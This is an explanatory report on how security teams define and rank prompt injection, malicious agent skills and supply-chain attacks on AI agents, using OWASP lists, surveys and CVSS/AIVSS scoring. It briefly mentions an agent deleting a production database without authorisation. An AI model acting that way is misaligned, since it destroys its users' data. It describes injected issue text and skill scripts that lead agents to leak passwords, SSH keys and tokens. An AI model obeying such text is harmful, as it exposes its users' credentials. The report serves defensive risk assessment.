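# How security teams rank prompt injection, malicious skills and supply-chain threats to AI agents

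## Prompt injection, malicious skills and supply-chain compromise defined

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading outside content and taking actions. Unlike a chatbot that drafts an email for a person to send, an agent with access to the mailbox can send the email itself. Companies use agents to write software, sort support requests and handle documents, and often give them passwords, access tokens and permission to run commands. An attacker who influences an agent may be able to use all of these.

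Security teams protecting AI agents are concerned with three threats. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A malicious skill is an add-on, made largely of written instructions, that its author built to harm whoever installs it. Supply-chain compromise is tampering with a component that the agent's owner already trusts, such as a software package or an update. Few teams can deal with all three at once, and how a team ranks them depends a good deal on how it distinguishes them and the criteria it uses.

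### One agent, one task

In a hypothetical example, a company sells invoicing software. A customer complains on its public issue tracker that exported invoices show the wrong dates, and a developer tells a coding agent to fix the problem.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the developer types anything. The agent then opens the issue, which puts a stranger's text in the model's input alongside the developer's request.

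One of the skill descriptions mentions invoice exports, so the agent loads that skill's instructions and follows them. To look at the affected records, it calls a tool server, a program that gives agents access to another system such as a database, commonly through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The server returns data and also supplies the descriptions the model uses to learn what each tool does. The repair needs a newer date library, so the agent installs one from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The installation can itself run code on the developer's machine.

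The issue, the skill, the tool server and the package each bring in content the developer did not write and probably will not read.

### An attack of each kind

Suppose the customer's complaint has a paragraph under the error log asking automated assistants to attach the project's settings file so that others can reproduce the bug. That file holds the database password, so if the agent complies, the password appears in a public comment. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in text the agent will read instead of sending them to the agent directly.

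In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. The post explains that language models are vulnerable because they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, without separating instructions from data. Database engines do separate the two, so developers could largely end an older attack, SQL injection, by keeping commands and values apart. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a comparable fix, and advises teams to assume that an attacker could do the worst that the agent's tools allow.

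Now suppose the developer had picked up the invoice skill from a public registry. Its instructions do repair dates, but they also tell the agent to first run a bundled "compatibility check", a script that sends the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, to a stranger's server. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) counts a skill as malicious when its behaviour would harm the installing user, the user's environment or the agent's intended operation. Offensive tools, such as a skill for breaking into other people's networks, fall outside that definition unless they also cause such harm.

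A vulnerable skill has flaws or broad permissions that an attacker could use, but it was not written to do harm. An example is a skill that looks up tax rates on a wiki page that anyone can edit. The distinction greatly affects the numbers. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, while 17.7% of the skills on ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw, fetched unvetted outside content. Many of those skills were designed to be harmless.

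In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker might target a date library that a company has relied on for years. The attacker steals the maintainer's password and publishes a new version with an extra installation step. When a developer's agent performs a routine update, that step copies the developer's access tokens. A tool server can also become malicious after users have connected, since whoever runs it can change its tool descriptions.

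Read strictly, the word "already" in the definition excludes components that were hostile from the start, since nobody tampered with them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports data that the security company Ox Security gathered between July and October 2026, in which 82% of the suspect tool servers were malicious in the first version observed. By the strict definition, most of these were malicious components rather than compromised ones. Many writers use "supply chain" for both, which probably explains some of the disagreement between published rankings.

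### What a skill contains

The three categories overlap most in skills because of how skills are built. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a header that must give a name (64 characters at most) and a description of what the skill does and when to use it (1,024 characters at most). The instructions follow the header and can be in any format. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates.

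An agent loads a skill in stages to save space. The header, which contains the name and description, loads at startup. The full SKILL.md loads when the agent judges that the skill fits the task, and the other files load only when the work calls for them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hostile instruction in the header therefore reaches the model as soon as someone installs the skill, even if nobody ever uses it. A reviewer who reads the instructions closely but skims the header is neglecting the more consequential part. The model never sees the code in scripts, because the agent runs them and receives only their output. *MalSkillBench* (2026) also lists the header, instructions and scripts as hiding places, and adds that a dishonest description can bias which skill the agent selects.

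Skills also require little consent from users. According to Li and colleagues, one approval at installation covers everything the agent can do, carries over to later sessions and still applies after the skill's content changes. A skill's author can list permitted tools in the header, but the specification marks that field as experimental. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies the field, but Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores it.

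Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, concludes that installing a malicious skill hands over complete control of the agent's identity. That seems right for an agent that runs with its user's full privileges, but too strong for one in a sandbox, which is sealed off from the rest of the machine. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md file runs in isolation on Anthropic's hosted service but can run with full local privileges in Claude Code.

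### Why the categories overlap

The three terms describe different aspects of an attack, so they can overlap. Supply-chain compromise is a route by which an attack gets in, and prompt injection is a technique. A malicious skill is an object that someone must deliver by some route and that must work by some technique. One attack can therefore correctly carry all three labels.

Li and colleagues sort threats into three layers: how a skill arrives and gains trust, what it does when it runs, and how its effects last or spread. They place supply-chain compromise in the first layer and prompt injection in the second, and observe that a supply-chain compromise may later surface as prompt injection.

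Confirmed malicious skills often combine malicious code with prompt injection. All 76 that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. The team found these skills with its own scanners, which look for such patterns, so the shares may partly reflect the search method. But *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of 157 confirmed malicious skills, likewise found 84.2% of their 632 vulnerabilities in the text of SKILL.md files.

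A July 2026 campaign could be classed as prompt injection, a malicious skill attack or a supply-chain compromise. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker copied a real project called Paperclip, including its skills, into a look-alike account. The copied skills appeared on the skills.sh registry on 5 July, still harmless, and began to gather installs. On 11 July the attacker added a setup document that presented a malicious command as part of the supported installation procedure. The command fetched code from the attacker's server and ran it to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials and access tokens. The combined install count for the related skills passed 1.7 million before the registry removed them, but Zenity does not know how many separate victims there were.

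This attack was a supply-chain compromise by entry route, because the content changed under names that people had already installed. The technique was prompt injection, because written instructions led agents to run the attacker's code, and the carrier was a malicious skill. A team that sorts attacks by effect would use none of these three labels and would call it credential theft.

Published accounts classify the campaign differently. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* treats it as a supply-chain hack with an AI twist, and notes that Zenity sells agent security. Li and colleagues file it under supply-chain compromise and credential harvesting, but not under prompt injection. Accounts also differ on an earlier exploit of the tool server for GitHub, the code-hosting site. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and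 Del Rosario, uses it to illustrate supply-chain vulnerabilities. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks.) Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite the same exploit as a case of an attacker hijacking an agent to extract private data.

Any ranking based on counts depends on how events are labeled. If each event gets one label, the rule for choosing that label determines which threat looks common. If events can have several labels, the totals count some events two or three times.

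### Severity, exploitability and exposure

Once a team has settled its categories, it still has to decide what makes one threat worse than another. It can use at least three criteria. Severity is how much harm follows if an attack succeeds. Exploitability is how easily an attacker can make it succeed. Exposure is how far the attack can reach a given organisation's agents, and what those agents can access once it does. Outsiders can estimate severity and exploitability for a typical case, but exposure depends on facts that only the organisation has.

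In this example, the invoicing company has an agent that sorts public issues and can only add labels and comments. The company's 200 developers may install skills from a public registry on their laptops. Agents also update packages on the dozen build servers that produce the software customers download.

| Threat | Severity | Exploitability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection through a public issue | Lowest: the agent can only label and comment | **Highest:** anyone with an account can file an issue | Lowest: one agent reads public issues |
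| Malicious skill from a registry | Middle: the attacker gets one developer's files and passwords | Middle: a developer has to choose and install the skill | **Highest:** 200 laptops accept such skills |
| Supply-chain compromise of a package | **Highest:** tampered code reaches every customer | Lowest: the attacker must first take over a maintainer's account | Middle: twelve servers install the package |

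A different threat ranks first in each column, and small changes in the set-up alter the rankings. If the issue-sorting agent also held the token for publishing releases, an injected issue could do as much damage as a tampered package, and it would still be the easiest attack to attempt. Security teams can quantify part of this judgement with scoring systems such as CVSS, which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, and AIVSS, OWASP's counterpart for agent vulnerabilities.

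### Finding, vulnerability, demonstrated attack, incident

Evidence about any of these threats also varies in strength. A finding is anything a scanner or tester reports before anyone has confirmed that it matters. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) deliberately call a scanner's hit a "positive" and treat it as evidence to weigh. An informational finding is weaker evidence still, because it records a property, such as a skill contacting an outside website, without showing that an attacker can exploit it.

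A vulnerability is a flaw that someone has confirmed an attacker could use. A demonstrated attack is one that researchers have carried out under conditions they chose. An incident requires a real attacker and a real target.

The coding agent Cline illustrates the difference between a vulnerability and an incident. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) disclosed a vulnerability that, between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026, could have let anyone with a GitHub account inject instructions into the agent that sorted Cline's issues, then steal the tokens for publishing Cline's releases. Cline's own account of the incident, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), reports that on 17 February an unauthorised party used a compromised token to publish an altered Cline package on npm, which installed another program on users' machines. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* connects the incident to the vulnerability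 and reports that the altered version stayed up for roughly eight hours. The vulnerability allowed prompt injection, while the people who installed the package were affected by a supply-chain compromise.

Writers often use "incident" more loosely than this. Li and colleagues analyse seven documented incidents involving skills. Attackers were behind two of them, the July campaign and an earlier one on ClawHub. One is a pair of flaws in Claude Code that Anthropic has since patched. Researchers carried out the other four. One team built a GIF converter that ran live ransomware, and another gained control of more than 26,000 agents belonging to designers, marketers and their employers. That last case is hard to classify because the agents were not test machines. Even if it counts, only three of the seven would be incidents in the strict sense.

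## How experts rank the threats when asked

Strictly defined incidents are hard to count, so security teams often begin with expert opinion. Between December 2025 and June 2026, OWASP produced two top-ten lists and one survey relevant to ranking threats to agents. Some of the same people worked on them, but their rankings of prompt injection and supply-chain compromise differ considerably.

### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

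The first list came out on 10 December 2025 after more than a year of work. In its announcement, OWASP (2025) credits over 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology suppliers. A review board with members from NIST (the US standards agency), the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and other organisations evaluated the list. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who led the project, report thousands of comments from contributors and reviewers. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) says the aim was to combine real incidents and exploits with expert views. In these accounts, the leaders describe no vote and no rule for ordering the entries.

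The table shortens the definitions in Sotiropoulos's slides and adds the examples from the leaders' post.

| Place | Entry | What goes wrong | Named example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent goal hijack | Hostile content changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak, in which a Copilot assistant leaked data |
| 2 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Amazon Q |
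| 3 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with more authority than it should have | None |
| 4 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Poisoned or fake tools, prompts, models or agents bring in hostile behaviour | The GitHub tool server exploit |
| 5 | Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| 6 | Memory and context poisoning | False content in memory steers later tasks | Gemini memory attack |
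| 7 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Attackers forge or alter messages between agents | None |
| 8 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | None |
| 9 | Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent too much | None |
| 10 | Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit |

Prompt injection corresponds most closely to goal hijack, which ranks first, but attackers can also use injected text to cause several of the other outcomes. Sotiropoulos's definitions of tool misuse and unexpected code execution both include manipulated prompts, so an email that tricks an agent into deleting records could count as goal hijack or as tool misuse, which ranks second.

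Malicious skills have no entry of their own and belong mainly under supply chain, which ranks fourth. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures that uses OWASP's codes, applies the supply-chain code to hostile skills as well as to packages, models and updates that an attacker has altered. The entry therefore doesn't show whether a team should vet new skills or lock down package updates first.

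OWASP also probably did not mean the numbers as a ranking. The announcement presents a list of risks and mitigations. On its web page for the list, OWASP (2025) calls the ten risks the most critical ones, without claiming that the first is worse than the fourth. However, *OWASP Releases First Top 10 List Targeting Security Risks* (2025), a report on the trade site SecurityInfoWatch, describes "a ranking of key risks". *The Agent Incident Registry* uses the list as an index of mechanisms and explicitly not as a severity score. That reading seems safer, and if it is right, fourth place is no evidence that supply-chain compromise matters less than goal hijack.

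TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes the list as based on real incidents rather than theory, but the examples only partly support this. Sotiropoulos credits the AutoGPT attack to Positive Security, a research firm, and in the Replit case an agent deleted a production database without an attacker. The leaders' post names no example for four entries, including identity abuse, which ranks third.

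### The Agentic Skills Top 10

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) puts malicious skills first. The list covers only risks to skills, and version 0.5, from June 2026, gives each a severity label:

- **Critical:** malicious skills, then supply-chain compromise.
- **High:** over-privileged skills, insecure metadata, unsafe deserialisation (loading stored data in a way that can run hidden code) and weak isolation.
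- **Medium:** update drift, poor scanning, no governance and cross-platform reuse.

Here the order does reflect a judgement about severity, at least between the three bands. A fairly small group made that judgement. OWASP credits the project lead, Ken Huang, six co-leaders, and contributors who sent in evidence, corrections and reviews. Its acknowledgements mention no poll. Huang also contributed to the December list.

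Malicious skills rank first on this list, but the ranking cannot show that they are worse than prompt injection through email, because OWASP did not consider email for the list. Prompt injection has no entry of its own either; OWASP treats it as one of the things a malicious skill does, and cross-references the malicious skills entry to the prompt injection entry on its separate list for language model applications.

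The two Critical risks, malicious skills and supply-chain compromise, also overlap, and OWASP cites the same campaign in support of both ratings. Under malicious skills, it cites ClawHavoc, a January 2026 campaign that it says involved 1,184 malicious skills from 12 publisher accounts. Under supply-chain compromise, it cites ClawHub's lack of automated scanning during the campaign and lists mass uploading of malicious skills as an attack scenario. Mass uploads would not count under the strict definition of supply-chain compromise, but taking over a trusted author's account, another of OWASP's scenarios, would.

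OWASP says research by the security company Snyk confirmed that all malicious skills combined hostile code with hostile instructions. But a few of the cases that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed contained only hostile code.

### The AIVSS contributor survey

In December 2025, OWASP polled experts who contribute to its AIVSS scoring system on the relative severity of ten "core" risks. Appendix D of version 0.8 of the AIVSS document reports the results. Part 1 lists the same ten risks, supposedly in "descending order of expert-assessed severity", but its order is very different from the one in Appendix D.

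| Risk | Survey result | Place in Part 1 | Main matches in the Agentic Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control violation | Highest | 2 | 3 and 10 |
| Insecure interaction with critical systems | Close behind | 7 | None |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Close behind | 10 | 1 |
| Multi-agent exploitation | Upper middle | 4 | 7 |
| Tool misuse | Upper middle | 1 | 2 and 5 |
| Memory and context manipulation | Upper middle | 6 | 6 |
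| Supply chain and dependency risk | Middle | 8 | 4 |
| Identity impersonation | Middle | 5 | 9 |
| Untraceability | Lower | 9 | None |
| Cascading failures | Lower | 3 | 8 |

Goal manipulation, the category closest to prompt injection, ranks near the top in the survey but last in Part 1. Cascading failures rank third in Part 1 but are in the survey's lowest group. OWASP doesn't explain the difference, but it says the survey is not intended to redefine the framework, so it may have settled Part 1's order earlier and not revised it. A team that followed Part 1's order instead of the survey's would deal with prompt injection last rather than almost immediately.

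The survey and the Agentic Top 10 both rank goal manipulation above supply chain, but their agreement is weak confirmation. OWASP describes the Top 10 as largely based on the AIVSS categories, and Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, co-leads AIVSS and sat on the Top 10's review board. OWASP also calls the survey an "external validation signal", which overstates its independence because the respondents were contributors.

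OWASP says supply-chain threats ranked in the middle because contributors seemed to regard them as significant but often dependent on other weaknesses, such as gaps in access control. The ranking depends partly on which weakness experts blame. If a tampered package steals a token the agent should never have held, one expert may call it a supply-chain failure and another an access control failure, even though they agree about the harm.

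The survey averages were also close together, with the highest and lowest only 31% of the scoring range apart. The appendix gives neither the number of respondents nor the scale, but suppose 30 people scored each risk from 1 to 10. The highest and lowest averages would then be about 2.8 points apart, and neighbouring risks would typically differ by about 0.3 points. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, each average would have a standard error (its typical sampling error) of about 0.46 points. Such a survey could probably distinguish the first risk from the last, but not reliably the first from the second.

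OWASP takes the narrow spread as support for its view that the risks are closely interdependent, but there are other explanations. If contributors rated each risk separately, they may have thought all ten were serious. If they ranked the risks against each other, a narrow spread would suggest disagreement, since complete agreement would spread the averages across the whole range. Without the individual answers, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

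### Surveys of security leaders

Chief information security officers (CISOs) pay for defences and are held responsible for breaches, so their opinions usefully complement those of OWASP's volunteers. But most surveys of CISOs measure concern, spending or experience, and few published results compare the three threats directly.

BCG, a consultancy, surveyed 302 CISOs in March 2026 with GLG, a firm that connects clients with experts. One question was "Which AI-related cybersecurity threats has your organization experienced", followed by a request to describe the impact. Asking about experience is clearer than asking about "concern", but the answers leave out attacks that nobody detected.

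BCG also asked which capabilities organisations were actively applying to protect AI systems and agents. According to its write-up, 41% of respondents had formal AI governance policies, 23% monitored or logged their agents, and fewer than 20% used prompt injection detection. BCG's slides give a base of 70, so the first two figures represent about 29 and 16 people. Even if the 70 were a random sample, the margin of error on the 41% would be roughly 12 percentage points either way.

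NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* is closer to the subject but comes from a company that sells agent security. The survey covered over 160 CISOs and security leaders and was out by December 2025, despite the title. NeuralTrust reports that 58% were concerned about prompt injection and 47% about unauthorised actions. These answers overlap, since attackers often use prompt injection to cause unauthorised actions.

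NeuralTrust also reports that 68% of the agent security events in its survey involved prompt injection. Only one in five organisations reported a breach involving an agent, or about 32 if the sample was 160, so the 68% is probably based on few cases. Only 16% of organisations validated their supply chain, compared with 42% that relied on monitoring. Organisations that do not check their components are unlikely to notice if an attacker tampers with one, so supply-chain compromise may look rarer than it is.

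Broad questions produce even less useful answers. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, another vendor survey, found that 92% of respondents were concerned about the security impact of AI agents, which doesn't show which threat to tackle first. Evanta, which runs communities for executives, asked more than 1,600 CISOs about their priorities for 2026. "Enabling and Protecting AI" came first, but Evanta had not offered that answer before, so CISOs may well have had the same priority a year earlier.

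### What votes can show and what distorts them

A vote can combine experience that no single organisation has. Experts may know of attacks that their clients will never disclose, or have tested systems that no attacker has reached yet. This makes expert opinion most valuable early on, when there is little other evidence.

In December 2025, the supply-chain entry in the Agentic Top 10 warned of poisoned tools and prompts, and ClawHavoc followed in January. The list deserves some credit for this, but not much, because ten broad categories will cover most attacks and the entry did not predict the size of a campaign or which registry it would hit. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises OWASP's lists on similar grounds, for lacking detail about how attacks appear and being hard to turn into controls. Cisco had an interest in finding fault because it was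 presenting its own framework, but the criticism seems fair.

Experts probably rank an attack higher if it is easy to remember. A vivid attack with a name, such as EchoLeak, is easier to remember than a routine theft of access tokens by a software package. Sotiropoulos and colleagues designed the entries in response to publicised cases, which keeps the list relevant to real systems but favours attacks that researchers chose to investigate and publicise.

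Rankings also depend on who takes part. Many of the endorsements in OWASP's announcement came from companies that sell agent security, including Zenity, Lasso Security and Palo Alto Networks. The effect on the order is hard to predict, since a company selling identity controls would benefit from a different ranking than one selling prompt filters. Commercial interest may do more to make agent threats as a whole seem important than to change their order.

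People who build agents can have different worries from security specialists. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers of agent products, a technical specialist in sales and marketing ranked redundant actions first and attacks on agents' external resources fourth. A software developer ranked sharing confidential information with tools first. Two research scientists ranked incomplete evaluation of agents first and left attacks on external resources out of their top five. These individual answers do not represent whole professions, but they suggest that a panel of security specialists will rank security threats higher than the people building the product would.

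The way a ballot groups threats can change the result even when nobody's opinion changes. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, 350 of the 451 records within the scope of the Agentic Top 10 carry more than one of its codes, so experts choosing between those categories are partly choosing between labels for the same incidents. If a ballot divides prompt injection into goal hijack, tool misuse and memory poisoning, the experts most worried about it may split their votes. If the same ballot combines malicious skills with tampered packages, that entry collects votes from experts worried about either.

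Averaging ranks can hide a disagreement that matters more than the average. Suppose ten experts rank four threats. Five work on email assistants and put prompt injection first, malicious skills second, memory poisoning third and supply-chain compromise last. The other five run build servers and swap the first and last places. Malicious skills then have the best average rank, 2, compared with 2.5 for both prompt injection and supply-chain compromise, although no expert ranked malicious skills first. Both groups may be right about their own systems, and a company with only email assistants should follow the first group rather than the average.

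A team that holds its own vote can avoid some of these problems by asking about severity, exploitability and exposure separately and keeping the individual answers. It can also leave close results as ties. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which combines an expert vote with incident data, leaves four of the lower risks unranked relative to each other because its results cannot separate them.

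## Severity scores for agent vulnerabilities

Votes rank broad categories of threat, but security teams also have to rank particular flaws in particular agents. They usually do this with a severity score, such as CVSS or AIVSS. Both scores look more exact than they are. SSVC, a method from 2019, replaces the score with a short series of questions.

### What CVSS v4.0 measures

FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Version 4.0 came out on 1 November 2023, according to NVD, the US government's database of known software flaws. In this version, an assessor makes eleven judgements about a flaw, and a published calculation turns them into a Base score.

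Five of the judgements concern how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, whether special conditions must hold, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether another person has to do something. In the other six, the assessor rates harm as loss of confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (someone alters data or behaviour) and availability (something stops working), once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent" systems.

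FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* distinguishes the vulnerable system, which has the flaw, from subsequent systems, which are anything else harmed when an attacker exploits that flaw and can include human safety. If a flaw in a tool server lets an attacker wipe the customer database behind it, the tool server is the vulnerable system and the database is a subsequent one. Agents often do their worst damage in subsequent systems, so OWASP tells assessors to count everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools, delegated permissions and messages to other agents.

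Two of OWASP's worked examples show how the judgements combine. In one, a state-backed attacker contributes hostile code to an open-source agent library, and the code takes over the machine when the agent starts. In the other, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal through conversation, so that it gives inaccurate answers without triggering any monitoring.

| Judgement | Compromised library | Gradual goal manipulation |
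|---|---|---|
| Where the attack can come from | The internet | The internet |
| Complexity | Low | High |
| Special conditions | None | None |
| Account on the system | None | None |
| Action by a user | None | Active |
| Harm to the vulnerable system (confidentiality, integrity, availability) | High, high, high | Low, low, none |
| Harm to subsequent systems | None | None |
| CVSS Base score | 9.3 (Critical) | 2.1 (Low) |

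Some of these entries are debatable. OWASP records no harm to subsequent systems from the compromised library, but says in the same example that the attacker would inherit the agent's full system identity and that the library may spread to other agents. By OWASP's own advice, at least some of this harm should probably count. In the goal manipulation example, OWASP records user action as "active" because the attacker has to talk to the assistant. Under CVSS, that entry applies only to action by someone other than the attacker, and correcting it would raise the score above 2.1.

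A Base score is also only part of a CVSS assessment. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), it measures severity and should not be used alone to judge risk. CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes Base scores as worst-case figures that don't account for where the software runs. Teams can adjust them with Threat metrics, which reflect whether attackers are using the flaw, and Environmental metrics, which reflect the organisation's set-up. If a team leaves these metrics blank, the calculation uses default values and still produces a score that looks complete.

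### Why prompt injection fits CVSS poorly

CVSS works best for a flaw that is in one place, behaves the same way each time and can be removed with a patch. Prompt injection vulnerabilities have none of these properties. An attack can arrive in any text the agent reads, and David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that a complete fix will ever exist.

Attack complexity is especially hard to rate because CVSS offers only "low" and "high". The same hidden instruction might fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, or work against one model but not its successor. An assessor could rate the complexity low because anyone can write such an instruction, or high because getting it to work reliably may take a lot of trial and error. Assessors who disagree about this will get different scores for the same weakness.

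The harm is just as hard to assess without knowing what the agent can access. Environmental metrics and the ratings for subsequent systems can capture some of this, so the objection is much stronger against a Base score alone than against full CVSS.

*SkillVetBench* (2026), which uses a language model to assess agent skills, gives examples of risks that CVSS can miss. A data exposure case scored 1.84 on CVSS and a supply-chain case scored 2.30. Both scores are Low, but *SkillVetBench* judged both cases "Suspicious" because the danger lay in written instructions that could send data out or in a component that the skill fetched while running. CVSS has no metric for how easily someone can hijack a prompt or for how one skill can amplify the effects of another. The "Suspicious" verdicts are *SkillVetBench*'s own, so they show that the two methods disagree but not which is right.

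Other researchers have found that CVSS gives similar scores to different attacks on language models. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, examined 56 attacks, including prompt injection and attempts to copy a model, and found that scores varied little across attack types. They used assessments by three language models, which may partly explain the uniformity. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which is about healthcare systems, reports that the older CVSS v3.1 gives quite different attacks similar exploitability values, and considers v4.0 better suited to such systems.

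### How AIVSS adjusts a CVSS score

The OWASP AIVSS project released version 0.8 of its scoring system on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). Spektion, a security company, still listed 0.8 as the current version in mid-2026.

OWASP's starting point is that an agent's abilities multiply the damage from an ordinary flaw. Its example is an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. In a passive reporting tool, the flaw is dangerous. In an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor, the same flaw is catastrophic. AIVSS therefore starts from the CVSS score and fills in part of the gap between that score and 10, according to what the agent can do:

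AIVSS = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M

C is the CVSS v4.0 score. F is the sum of ten factors describing the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T reflects how mature the exploit is: 0.50 if no exploit is known, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists, and 1.00 if attackers are using it. M reflects mitigation: 1.00 if it is weak or absent, 0.83 if partial, and 0.67 if strong.

The table gives a shortened version of OWASP's definition of a full score for each factor. The last column lists the scores for an invented coding agent, similar to the one at the invoicing company.

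| Factor | What earns a full score of 1 | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 1 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions | 1 |
| Context | Acts on many signals from its surroundings | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Behaves variably, with weak guards | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
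| Persistence | Keeps memory across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | Takes on different roles or crosses customer boundaries | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Works in complex groups of agents | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Changes its own tools or generates and runs code | 1 |
| F | | 7 |

Suppose a team has three findings about this agent. A tester has shown that text in a public issue can redirect the agent (C = 5.3, T = 0.97). The agent also has a malicious skill that attackers are using (C = 8.6, T = 1.00) and a date library with a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited (C = 7.5, T = 0.50). There are no mitigations, so M is 1.

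For the injection, the gap between 5.3 and 10 is 4.7. Multiplying 4.7 by 0.7 and then by 0.97 gives an uplift of about 3.2, and adding that to 5.3 gives 8.5.

| Finding | CVSS | Uplift | AIVSS | AIVSS band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skill | 8.6 | 1.0 | 9.6 | Critical |
| Prompt injection | 5.3 | 3.2 | 8.5 | High |
| Dependency flaw | 7.5 | 0.9 | 8.4 | High |

The injection ranks last by more than two points under CVSS alone. Under AIVSS it scores slightly higher than the dependency flaw, but OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equal, so the malicious skill ranks first and the other two tie.

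### How the inputs affect the ranking

The tie depends heavily on T. If someone published a proof of concept for the dependency flaw, its score would rise from 8.4 to 9.2, which is Critical and ahead of the injection. The same would happen if the assessor left T at OWASP's default of 0.97. If a team assesses T carefully for some findings and leaves it at the default for others, its ranking could therefore reflect differences in how it scored the findings rather than in how severe they are.

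Evidence of real attacks has surprisingly little effect on the score. The injection scores 6.9 with no known exploit, 8.5 with a proof of concept and 8.6 with active attacks. Moving from a proof of concept to active attacks can add at most 0.3, and only when the CVSS score is 0 and the agent has the maximum score on every factor.

OWASP gives two reasons for the small gap. Attacks on agents are often written in plain language, so an attacker can reuse a published example without compiling or adapting much. Attackers also increasingly use AI to turn descriptions of flaws into working exploits. Both reasons support treating a proof of concept as urgent. But a team with ten proven flaws and time to fix only one would want to know which one attackers are using, and the score barely helps with that.

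A high F also compresses differences in CVSS. For the coding agent, with T at 0.97 and no mitigation, each additional point of CVSS adds only about 0.32 points to the AIVSS score. Any finding with a CVSS score from 0.5 to 6.7 is rated High, and anything above that is Critical. Even a CVSS score of 0, which means no harm, would produce an AIVSS score of 6.8 if someone entered it into the formula.

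This is a serious problem for informational findings. A scanner that assigns each of them a small CVSS score could fill the High band with observations that nobody has shown to matter. Setting T to 0.50 helps, since the CVSS score of 0 would then become 3.5, but the assessor has to override the default.

The ten factors also count equally. For the injection, each full factor adds about 0.46 points, whether the agent gains control of the company's cloud accounts or starts keeping memories between sessions. OWASP lists which factors matter most for each threat, but the formula gives them no extra weight. The list singles out self-modification for supply-chain risk, yet OWASP scores that factor zero in its own supply-chain example.

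AIVSS treats non-determinism only as a factor that increases severity. An unpredictable agent is harder to defend and test, which is a reason to raise the score, but an injection that works only occasionally is also less useful to an attacker.

### Mitigation and the CVSS "floor"

A vulnerability's final score can fall below its CVSS score, which OWASP calls the "baseline risk floor", because the mitigation factor multiplies the whole sum, including the CVSS part. The malicious skill has a CVSS score of 8.6, but its final score drops from 9.6 to 8.0 with partial mitigation and to 6.4 with strong mitigation.

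A finding with strong mitigation can score at most 6.7, so it can't be rated High or Critical. Partial mitigation caps the score at 8.3, just short of Critical. A lower score makes sense if the controls work, but the score then depends heavily on one label. A malicious skill in active use would count as Medium if someone marked the agent's sandbox as "strong".

Mitigations qualify as strong only if they are effective, validated and consistently enforceable in real operation. OWASP assumes no mitigation by default because defences for agents are often incomplete, untested or easy to bypass. It goes no lower than 0.67 because it believes no defence can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. Its contributors agreed on that value provisionally, to be adjusted when organisations report how well their mitigations work. This is a reasonable way to start a scoring system, but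 the 33% reduction is still an informed guess, so a team should be wary of letting it decide which of two findings comes first.

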